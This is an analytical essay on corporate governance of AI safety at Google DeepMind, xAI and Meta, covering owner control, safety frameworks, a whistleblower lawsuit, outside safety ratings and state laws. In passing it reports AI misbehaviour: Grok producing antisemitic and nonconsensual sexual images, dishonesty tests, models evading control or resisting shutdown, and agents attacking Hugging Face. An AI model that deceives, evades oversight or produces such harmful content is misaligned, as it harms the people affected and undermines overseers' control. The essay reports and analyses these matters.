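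Google DeepMind's safety staff can get good information, because they work in the same organization as the people who train the models. How much of it reaches Alphabet's board is less clear. The directors on the AGI Futures Council probably hear about the main risks, but the framework doesn't guarantee that they see test results or safety cases. They also oversee a search engine, YouTube and a cloud business, so they can give AI safety only part of their attention.

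The Launch Review forum has the authority to approve releases and so, presumably, to refuse them, but the AGI Futures Council does not. Although Pichai has no defined role in the framework, he has more influence over safety than either body because he can replace the head of the lab whenever he likes.

None of these arrangements is durable. Google has published four versions of its framework since May 2024 and says it expects the text to "evolve substantially". Internal bodies must review each new version, but nobody outside the company has to approve it. OpenAI must at least notify California's attorney general before weakening its safety committee. DeepMind's founders seem to have understood this problem by 2014, and their ethics board shows how easily a parent company can let a safeguard lapse.

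Google is not publicly known to have cancelled or postponed a release because one of its councils objected. The councils may have stopped or delayed releases privately, or obtained better safeguards before a launch.

Alphabet could improve on this without making the lab independent. Its board could create a committee of outside directors that receives every safety case in full from the safety staff and must approve the general release of any model that reaches a critical level. If Alphabet published the committee's charter, shareholders and reporters would at least notice when the board changed it. Page and Brin could still use their votes to replace the directors, but a new head of the lab could not abolish the committee without the board.

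## Two companies under one person's control: xAI and Meta

Alphabet's chief executive can replace the head of Google DeepMind, but nobody can replace Elon Musk at xAI or Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. Each man runs his company and controls most of its votes, so directors can advise him but hardly overrule him. An owner's worry about AI is not enough to make a company careful. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, while Zuckerberg is mainly concerned that a few companies and governments might control it, yet by the middle of 2026 Meta had the stronger safety function, at least on paper.

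### How much control each man has

xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026. SpaceX then prepared to join the Nasdaq stock exchange. Its filing of 20 May gave Musk 85.1% of the votes, investingLive (2026) reported. He held 12.3% of the Class A shares, the kind sold to the public, which carry one vote each. He also held 93.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten. Selling new Class A shares hardly weakens a position like this. On those figures, an offering equal to 5% of all existing shares would have cost him less than one percentage point of the votes.

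Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so pension funds complained in a letter that he can lose these jobs only by voting against himself, according to Fortune (2026). At most companies with a controlling shareholder, the directors could at least dismiss the chief executive and wait for him to replace them, but SpaceX's directors can't. According to SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, Musk elects a majority of the board through his Class B shares and the remaining directors through his combined votes. SpaceX also planned to use Nasdaq's exemptions for controlled companies, as Anthropic later did.

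The merger and the listing, planned for 12 June, made xAI's finances and ownership easier to see. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) highlighted a loss of $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month. But public investors gained almost no influence over xAI, and its parent's directors must now oversee rockets and satellites as well as AI. Echo Wang of Reuters reported that SpaceX's rules could also force shareholders to take disputes to arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so a shareholder dispute over xAI's safety might never produce public testimony like that about OpenAI in *Musk v. Altman*.

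Zuckerberg has a smaller majority at Meta. A shareholder resolution in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* puts his share of the votes at more than 61% and calls for the board to move to one vote per share within about seven years. Barchart (2026) reported that shareholders defeated outside investors' proposals at the annual meeting in May 2026. Holders of just over 92% of the votes took part. If Zuckerberg had 61%, he cast about two-thirds of the votes at the meeting, so a proposal could have failed even if every other shareholder had voted for it.

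### Musk's warnings and xAI's safety framework

In March 2023, the month he founded xAI, Musk signed an open letter that asked AI labs to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. He promised that xAI would be a safer alternative to OpenAI, according to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. These statements helped xAI recruit. Devin Kim, an engineer who later sued the company, says he joined partly because he expected Musk's company to take the risks seriously.

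xAI was slow to write down what it would do about them. In February 2025 it published xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) and promised an updated version within three months. It missed that deadline, Dataconomy (2025) reported in May. The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development". xAI later disclosed, in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), that it had begun training its Grok 4 model around September 2024. The draft therefore did not cover Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 before it had finished a framework that did.

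The launch came a day after Grok's best-known failure. On 8 July 2025 the chatbot, which replies to users on X, praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and singled out people with Ashkenazi Jewish surnames. xAI blamed bad code, but Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, allege in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) that xAI had tried to correct a supposed political bias with clumsy instructions instead of better training, and that Musk wanted his models to reject anything he considered "woke". Either way, xAI had not tested the change well enough before release.

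Six weeks later xAI published its first finished version, the *Risk Management Framework* (2025). It rewrote the framework in December 2025 to comply with a new California law, and again for the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June.

| Commitment | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry | Yes | No |
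| Keep the model's dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a standard test | Yes | No |
| Protect staff who anonymously report breaches of the framework | Yes | No |
| Develop, sell or use a model only if xAI judges its risks acceptable | No | Yes |
| Say who makes that judgment | No | No |

The limit on dishonesty was lax. It was based on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie, and a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would have passed. Still, outsiders can catch a company that exceeds even a lax numerical limit. The newer rule is worded more firmly than most of xAI's earlier commitments, which often used the word "may", but it is much harder to check because xAI decides what counts as acceptable and no longer publishes the limits it once used.

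xAI's view of the danger from hacking became more serious over the same six months. In December it wrote that its models were still worse at offensive hacking than a human professional, so it relied on training them to refuse. By June xAI thought that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help with planning and carrying out attacks, and it described additional filters and monitoring. This is a real improvement. But it came with a governance section of only two sentences, which gives no board, committee or executive the job of approving a release.

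The December version had at least assigned each danger "risk owners" who were to carry out periodic audits. These audits were weak because the people responsible for reducing a risk were also checking whether they had done so.

### Grok's image abuses and Musk's testimony

Dataconomy had already reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in photos on request. Kim's lawyers say that in the months after September 2025, Grok was generating sexual images of people without their consent, including images of minors. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a global uproar over how widely people used Grok to make such images.

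None of this broke xAI's framework, which concerns disasters such as biological attacks. The images are better evidence of how the company treats a problem it has been told about. Blocking requests to undress people is much easier than proving that a model can't help build a weapon, and Musk had the power to order the block. Yet the uproar came months after the press had described the problem.

Musk had to answer questions about safety at xAI when he testified against OpenAI in April 2026. His lawyers had failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). He admitted that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them. OpenAI's lawyer also confronted him about having called OpenAI's safety team "jackasses".

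The name may have confused him, since most of the industry calls these documents model cards or system cards. But a chief executive who regularly read them before approving a release would probably have recognized what the lawyer meant.

### The Kim lawsuit

Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court on 9 June 2026, three days before the planned listing. He alleges that xAI fired him for raising concerns about safety and discrimination. Neither company responded immediately when Reuters asked for comment, and no later reply or ruling appears to be public.

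Kim says he joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and reported directly to Musk. After a promotion that December, he reported to Jimmy Ba, one of xAI's founders. He says he warned Ba and others that Grok might give usable help with bombs or biological weapons, and asked them to strengthen the tests and train Grok better to refuse such requests. He alleges that Ba replied that "AI safety is useless", and said on another occasion that AI would "kill us all anyway".

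Kim moved to the safety team full time after the Hitler outputs. In August 2025 he concluded in a report that Grok discriminated against certain racial groups. He says that he updated Musk on the project on 12 September, and that Musk complained that Ba could not name any rubric xAI used to evaluate its models. Three days later, shortly before Kim was due to present his work to the company's leaders, Ba dismissed him and told him the project was "not working out". Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, objected by telephone during the meeting. Kim wrote to Musk that night to ask for his job back and got no answer. Most of the safety team then left, according to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight.

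These are one side's claims, and no opposing lawyer has yet questioned Kim about them under oath. He wants damages, partly for stock he says he lost. Shortly before he sued, he also became president of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks co-founded, so the witness who could best support Kim's account isn't fully independent of him. Kim's claim about the safety team has some outside support. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. But xAI had not answered the institute's survey, so it may have had staff the institute did not know about.

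Kim blames Ba much more than Musk. He says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored this. He alleges that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests that European law required, and that Musk had to step in. If this is true, Musk's concern about safety was real and sometimes changed what xAI did. But it had an effect only when a dispute reached him and he chose to act, and he had several other companies to run. When an owner leaves daily decisions to a manager with no interest in safety, the company will mostly follow that manager's policy.

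The dismissal also came less than four weeks after xAI promised to protect employees who anonymously reported breaches of its framework. That promise may not have covered Kim, because he raised his concerns openly and racial bias was outside the framework's main subjects. The promise would have been more useful if it had protected anyone who reported a serious danger, anonymously or not.

### Zuckerberg's case for spreading AI widely

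On 28 July 2026 Zuckerberg argued that making "personal superintelligence" widely available would help protect against a few companies and governments controlling AI, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. He developed the argument in a 6,500-word essay on 10 August. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quotes him as calling the balance of power "the foundation of safety".

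This position has some merit. A company that keeps its best model to itself asks everyone else to trust its leaders, and the record of such companies gives people reasons to hesitate. Sharing a model also helps defenders in some fields. If a hacker uses AI to find a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital can use the same AI to find and repair it.

The argument is much weaker for biological weapons. A person who releases a new pathogen needs to succeed only once, while the defenders need vaccines, factories and months of work, even if they all have the same model as the attacker. The argument also doesn't cover AI that escapes human control. If a model turned out to behave dangerously, its developer could remove it from its own servers but not from the thousands of computers belonging to other people who had downloaded it.

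Openness also suits Meta commercially. Fortune (2026) read the essay as a criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, and Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treated the plan as another attempt to fix a struggling AI strategy. Zuckerberg may believe what the essay says, but statements that help the speaker's business are weak evidence of what he would do if safety and business conflicted. Nothing in his case for balance would reduce his own majority of Meta's votes.

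### New people at Meta, and a new framework

Zuckerberg rebuilt Meta's AI leadership in June 2025, when Meta made a deal with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and put Alexandr Wang in charge of its AI work (*Life After Llama*). *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes how a single phone call led to a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and a bet of more than $100 billion. Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

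Dawn Song became Meta's vice president of AI research in June 2026, according to *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026). In September, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Tulloch had delayed his departure until Meta launched its new family of Muse models. No public evidence connects either move to safety.

Meta's safety rules became much more detailed under Wang. In April 2026 Meta published version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking and, for the first time, loss of control. Staff first test a model without its safeguards. Wang, as chief AI officer, and the director of alignment and risk then rate the danger as critical, high, or moderate or lower. That rating determines which safeguards Meta needs. Before release, staff assess the danger that remains,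 and the two executives can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model.

Meta's framework adds loss of control as a risk category and makes specific commitments about it, even though the company's owner sees concentrated power as the main danger. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says the company now tests how models behave when they have more autonomy and whether the controls on that behavior work. Under the framework, Meta will publish a description of how each frontier model should behave, including that it should accept being shut down and not seek power by coercion, and then report how well the model complies. Meta must also disclose training changes that could make a model's reasoning harder to read.

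Meta has applied the framework to at least two models. In its April *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risks acceptable and explained the evidence behind the launch. In July Meta (2026) rated the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, as "high risk" before safeguards, though it rated loss of control only "moderate or lower". Meta released the model after concluding that several layers of safeguards had brought every risk down to that level. Publishing the "high risk" rating is modest evidence of revealed commitment, since it might put off some customers.

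The main weakness is that Wang both builds the models and approves them. The director of alignment and risk works under him and depends on him for staff and computing power. Employees can report violations anonymously under rules Meta is still developing, but every report, even one about Wang, eventually goes to Wang and the director. At Anthropic, a complaint about the executive in charge of the safety policy can go to a member of the board. The Future of Life Institute also criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which could discourage employees from speaking up.

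### Closed in April, open in August

When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download, run and modify the model. Meta had long done this with its Llama models. Muse Spark was its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Four months later Meta changed direction again, releasing Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that can run on a single graphics chip, and promising to open the weights of the much more capable Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

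Meta says the same safety standards apply to open and closed models. They are much harder to meet for an open one. Meta described four kinds of protection for Muse Spark in April:

- It filters dangerous material out of the training data. This still helps after a release, though other people can add the material back through further training.
- It trains the model to behave safely. Anyone with the weights can try to train this behavior away.
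- It puts guardrails in its products. People who run the model on their own computers don't have them.
- It monitors live traffic for unexpected problems. It can't see what happens on other people's machines.

Muse Spark 1.1 needed several layers of safeguards to reduce its risks. If version 1.2 is at least as capable, Meta has to show that it would be acceptably safe without some of those layers. The framework requires an updated safety report when a model goes from closed to open. That report would be a good test of the framework. Meta announced the release in advance, alongside Zuckerberg's essay, so if Wang and the director had found a serious problem, they would have had to disappoint their controlling shareholder in public.

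### Why the more worried owner has the weaker safety function

Worry about AI can make a founder hurry. If Musk thinks his competitors are careless, he has a reason to build the most capable system before they do, and each month of testing may seem to him to give a less careful company a month's advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic have used similar arguments. A leader can sincerely hold this view and still spend very little on safety staff.

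The companies also started from different positions. Meta already required a risk review for new products and had staff who checked that teams followed it, so Wang could add AI rules to an existing system. xAI grew from about 30 employees to thousands of workers while trying to catch up with larger competitors. Careful procedures are hard to build at that speed unless a senior leader insists on them, and if Kim is right, Ba did the opposite.

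Part of the difference between the two companies may be in what they report, and Meta's conduct could be closer to xAI's than their documents suggest. Meta answered the Future of Life Institute's survey and xAI didn't, and in the institute's July ranking Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Two companies are also too few to establish a general rule about founders who worry about AI. But they do show that an owner's warnings are a poor substitute for a safety team with a budget and a manager who listens to it.

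A company controlled by one person can quickly strengthen or weaken its safety commitments. Meta didn't need outside consent to adopt its stricter framework, and xAI didn't need it to drop its numerical limits six months after restating them. But the harm from weakening commitments can outlast the benefit from strengthening them, because Zuckerberg can withdraw a good framework next year, while nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded its weights.

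### What could check either owner

| Question | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Does it get the information? | The framework gives SpaceX's board no right to see test results | Wang and the director of alignment and risk get full results; the board has only general oversight |
| Does it have the authority? | The framework doesn't say who can stop a release | Wang and the director can withhold approval, but Zuckerberg can replace them |
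| Can those it checks remove or rewrite it? | Yes, and only Musk's own votes can remove him | Yes, and Zuckerberg's votes can replace the directors |
| Has it been used? | Kim alleges that Musk overruled a manager once | Meta added safeguards to a high-risk model, but has no publicly known case of a blocked release |

Neither company has a safeguard that would work against its owner. If Kim's account of the European tests is accurate, the most effective check at xAI in the public record is Musk. Meta's framework could restrain a product team that wanted to launch too early, and perhaps Wang if the director were stubborn enough, but it would be unlikely to restrain Zuckerberg.

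Outside shareholders can't change this without the owner's votes, but Musk and Zuckerberg could each do it faster than almost anyone else in the industry. Either could give independent trustees a special class of stock with the right to elect a safety committee, as Anthropic did to let trustees elect part of its board. Giving up some control would be much stronger evidence of commitment to safety than another essay or warning.

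Smaller steps would also help. SpaceX's board could require xAI to name the person who approves releases and to restore published limits on test results. Meta could have its director of alignment and risk report to independent directors as well as to Wang, and could require those directors' consent before it publishes the weights of any model it rates as high risk without safeguards.

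## What outside ratings show about the differences between companies

Evidence about any one company depends on what happened to become public through lawsuits, leaks and filings. Outside raters ask the same questions about every company, so their results are easier to compare. Three ratings with different methods all rank Anthropic and OpenAI above Meta, and the two that cover xAI rank it below Meta. But the ratings are much weaker evidence about leaders than about companies. A company's score can change a lot while the same person controls it, and raters mostly see what companies choose to publish.

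### How the AI Safety Index is made

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. The index grades nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French developer Mistral. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents. They also sent each company 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

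Seven outside experts then graded the evidence. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Not every expert graded all six of the index's domains, and each chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domains, using a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

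| Company | Winter 2025 (evidence to 8 November 2025) | Summer 2026 (evidence to 3 June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

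The letter grades make some small changes look larger than they are. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, and the index's text still gives it a C+ in one place. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta's score rose. Safety practices may have worsened across the industry, or the experts may have expected more of companies whose models had become more dangerous. The panel also changed, as two experts left and one joined. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much this affected the scores.

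The domain grades show where the five main companies differ. In each cell, the earlier grade comes first.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment: tests of the company's models | B → C+ | B → C+ | C+ → C+ | D → D+ | D → D- |
| Current harms: benchmark results, incidents, military use | C+ → B- | C- → C | C → C | D+ → D- | F → F |
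| Safety frameworks | C+ → B- | C+ → C+ | C+ → C | D+ → C- | D+ → D |
| Existential safety: plans for controlling far more capable AI | D → D+ | D → D+ | D → D | F → F | F → F |
| Governance: legal structure, protection for whistleblowers | B- → B | C+ → C | C- → C- | D → D+ | D → F |
| Information sharing: disclosure, positions on regulation | A- → B+ | B → B- | C → B- | D- → D+ | C → D |

Between the two editions, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, yet the grade for its safety framework rose. One expert thought dropping the promise had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel apparently gave more weight to the new policy's detail and its promises of outside review. A reviewer who cared mainly about whether a company would pause could reasonably have lowered the grade.

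None of the nine companies scored above a D+ for existential safety, and none had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do serious harm. Differences between leaders can't explain these shared failings. Cost, competition and immature science are more likely reasons.

### What leaders say and what their companies lobby for

The experts found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring messages that did not match their companies' conduct. The Future of Life Institute concluded that stated commitments were therefore an unreliable guide to safety practice. Most of its detailed examples concern lobbying, so the evidence is stronger on the companies' political activity than on how they test or release models.

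The experts contrasted the public statements of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Google's record on regulation, which they called "largely uncooperative". They criticized OpenAI for opposing SB 53, a California law on AI safety, for backtracking on Illinois legislation within a month, and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group. Elon Musk had personally supported SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, but his company xAI was silent on most other policy questions. Musk has spent years warning about AI, though, so "reassuring" is an odd description of him.

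The gap also means different things at different companies. Hassabis ran Google's AI lab but not its lobbying, so the gap there may reflect his limited influence over Google's position on a bill rather than insincerity. Musk has no such excuse, because nobody at xAI could have stopped him from making the company support a law he favored. Sam Altman's position is closer to Musk's, since a chief executive can normally decide what the company tells legislators.

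### Scores for written safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues rated only what twelve companies had written in their frontier safety frameworks. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%.

These scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately demanding. But a company that copied the best existing rule on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The room for improvement is largest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median is 20%. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from AI, but banks and nuclear plants have had risk committees and auditors for decades. So a missing committee is better evidence of a leader's choices than a missing measurement, unless the committee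 exists and the company left it out of the document.

OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, both scored 90% for a board committee that oversees risk. OpenAI's framework lets its Safety and Security Committee review management's decisions and lets the board reverse them, and Naver's gives the final decision to its board or risk committee. Anthropic got 25% because its directors received safety reports but its policy named no committee to deal with them. The other nine companies got 10% or less.

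The seven companies that scored zero on internal audit were OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft did best, with 50%, though its framework didn't make clear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure. Anthropic got 25%, and Google DeepMind and xAI got 10% each. So the two companies whose frameworks described the strongest board committees described no internal auditors to tell those committees when management's controls were failing. OpenAI's committee can require reports from management, but the framework does little to ensure that the committee hears bad news from anyone else.

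Scores like these go out of date quickly. Anthropic was scored on its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026, and its board now has a safety and risk committee. Meta replaced its framework in April 2026. Stelling and colleagues did their work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third with 24%. They disclosed SaferAI's role, but G42's score warrants more caution than the others.

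### Promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined them in 2024, but xAI did not sign. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments. A company got a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about 76% of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest.

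The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first, and Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table compares the five main companies' results in this rating and the other two.

| Company | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Written frameworks, mostly from 2025 | White House commitments, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83.3% |
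| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 76.7% (all of Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 66.7% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Did not sign |

The White House scores record what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. OpenAI came first, even though it dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams that year. It failed the indicator on empowering its trust and safety teams, but that was only one of 30 indicators.

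The agreement at the top of the table is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the ratings draw on some of the same evidence. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its grades on safety frameworks, although its experts did the grading. All three ratings also depend heavily on company documents.

Lower in the rankings, the order depends on the rating method. Meta's written framework scored slightly above Google DeepMind's because it made firmer commitments to work out how harm might occur and to monitor released models, while Google's relied more on phrases like "if deemed necessary". The AI Safety Index also counts research and outside testing, where Google DeepMind is well ahead. The framework scores are more useful for holding a company to its word, and the Index is more useful for judging how much safety work it does.

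### Why Meta rose and xAI fell

Between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mark Zuckerberg controlled Meta and Musk controlled xAI throughout, so a change of owner can't explain either movement.

Small gaps between the earlier scores partly explain the change in ranking. In the earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute scored xAI, Z.ai and Meta within 0.07 points of one another, so their order meant very little. Meta then gained 0.22 points, but it would have come fourth in 2026 even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that. xAI's drop of 0.52 points is harder to dismiss.

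The institute's survey probably contributed too. xAI answered it in 2025 but not in 2026, and Meta did the reverse. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and the answers also supply evidence for other indicators, especially on whistleblowing. xAI's grade fell by a full letter in both information sharing and governance, and Meta's largest gain was in information sharing, as one would expect if the survey mattered a lot. But the experts graded whole domains, so nobody can isolate the survey's effect. xAI may also have stopped answering because it had less to report. If the institute is right that xAI had no meaningful safety team by then, the company may have had nobody left to answer the survey.

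The scandal over Grok's sexual images explains little of the fall, because xAI already had an F for current harms. Even a drop from the top of the F range to zero in that domain would have lowered its overall score by only about 0.1 points.

Part of Meta's improvement was real, at least in its written policies. Its grade for frameworks rose from D+ to C- after it replaced its framework. The experts also noticed a change in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after what the institute called a leadership reshuffle. Alexandr Wang took charge of Meta's AI work in June 2025, five months before the earlier edition's cut-off, but a new executive needs time to rewrite policies. Meta did not change owners, so a new owner cannot explain the change, but managers below Zuckerberg may explain some of it, and he may also have changed his own mind.

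xAI's score moved by 0.52 points in seven months under one owner, which suggests that smaller differences between companies don't mean much. Anthropic and OpenAI are 0.38 points apart, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind are 0.27 apart. The order of these three has been stable, since none of their scores moved by more than 0.07, but gaps this small are poor evidence that one chief executive cares more about safety than another. The gap of about two points between Anthropic and xAI is far too large for a missing survey to explain.

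### Disclosure is easier to score than safety

If a company protects its models well but says nothing about how, raters may score it as if it had no protection. Wang and colleagues gave eleven of their sixteen companies zero for securing model weights against theft, and the average score was 17%. Some of the eleven probably had poor security, but others may have had good reasons not to describe their defenses to potential thieves.

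Ratings can also give a company too much credit. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation. In 2026 one of the AI Safety Index's experts called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding against it. The index's section on current harms covers some of these problems because it includes incidents and lawsuits. But the institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

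One alternative is to test the models themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. One of its five evaluations checks whether models keep refusing when users try to get around their refusals. A company can't improve its results by publishing a better policy. But the tests don't measure whether a model would evade human control or whether anyone at the company could stop a dangerous release, so they measure leadership even less directly.

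Outside auditors could check claims that raters now have to take on trust. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Raters will benefit only if the auditors see internal records and can publish what they find.

The AI Safety Index also omits most of the events of late 2026. Its evidence stops before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Google DeepMind changed leaders and Anthropic delayed a training run. The Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition on its website in early December.

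### The graders' own views

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its experts share its concerns. Some of these views are part of the scoring. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could take safety seriously and still think such a ban unwise.

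Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies whose models anyone can download and modify. The complaint is partly fair, because one indicator covers protections that stop customers from training away a model's safeguards, and a company can hardly enforce those once people have the weights. But Mistral also hadn't published a safety framework, which openness didn't prevent. Meta has released open models and published a detailed framework.

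The experts' worries probably lower every company's grade, which matters less for comparisons. But they affect the ranking when a company rejects the experts' priorities. For example, Zuckerberg thinks spreading AI widely is a safety measure, and he gets little credit in the index for acting on that belief.

### Separating the leader from the company

Nine companies are too few to isolate the effect of leadership, because they also differ in size, money, products and the laws they must follow. In the White House study, the six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The members were mostly very large or well funded, and the group had published guidance on meeting such commitments. Those advantages could explain the higher scores even if the members'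 chief executives were no more careful than those of the other ten companies.

Ratings also reflect differences in the laws companies face. The Future of Life Institute says that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect Chinese regulation and not their own leadership on safety. Similarly, xAI rewrote its framework in December 2025 to comply with California law. A higher grade after such a rewrite is a sign that the company follows the law, but it doesn't show what Musk would have done without that law.

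Adjusting statistically for these differences would not fully solve the problem, even with many more companies, because leaders create some of the differences. For example, Anthropic's founders chose to set up its trust, so comparing only companies with similar legal structures would leave out one of the founders' most important decisions.

A better approach is to compare one company before and after it changes leaders. This is possible at Google DeepMind, where Koray Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis two months after the index's cut-off. For a fair comparison, the institute could ask the same experts to grade the evidence from both periods at the same time, with separate grades for what the company disclosed and what it did. Even then, similar grades could mean either that the two men have similar priorities or that the priorities of Sundar Pichai, their superior at Alphabet, matter more.

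## Laws that require safety governance whoever is in charge

In December 2025 xAI rewrote its safety framework because a new California law required it, although Elon Musk controlled the company before and after. A law like this sets a minimum that applies whoever is in charge. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set one for developers of the largest models. In Europe, a code of practice describes how such developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. All three mostly require companies to write down how they manage severe risks, follow what they wrote and report serious incidents. None requires a company to get official approval before releasing a model.

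| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | AI Act rules enforceable since August 2026 for new models, from August 2027 for older ones |
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Companies that sign, for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
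| Framework | Publish it and comply with it | The same | Give it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary if necessary |
| Responsibility for safety | Describe internal governance; no required post or board committee | The same, plus three contacts for officials | Separate roles for the board, executives and auditors |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
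| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff and requires an anonymous channel | No provision | Treats non-retaliation as a sign of a healthy culture |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model might do this by giving expert help with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

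A large developer's framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company defines dangerous levels of ability, checks its safeguards before a release and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must comply with the framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it chooses what to promise. SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause in February 2026, or xAI from dropping its numerical limits in June. A company that makes a material change only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

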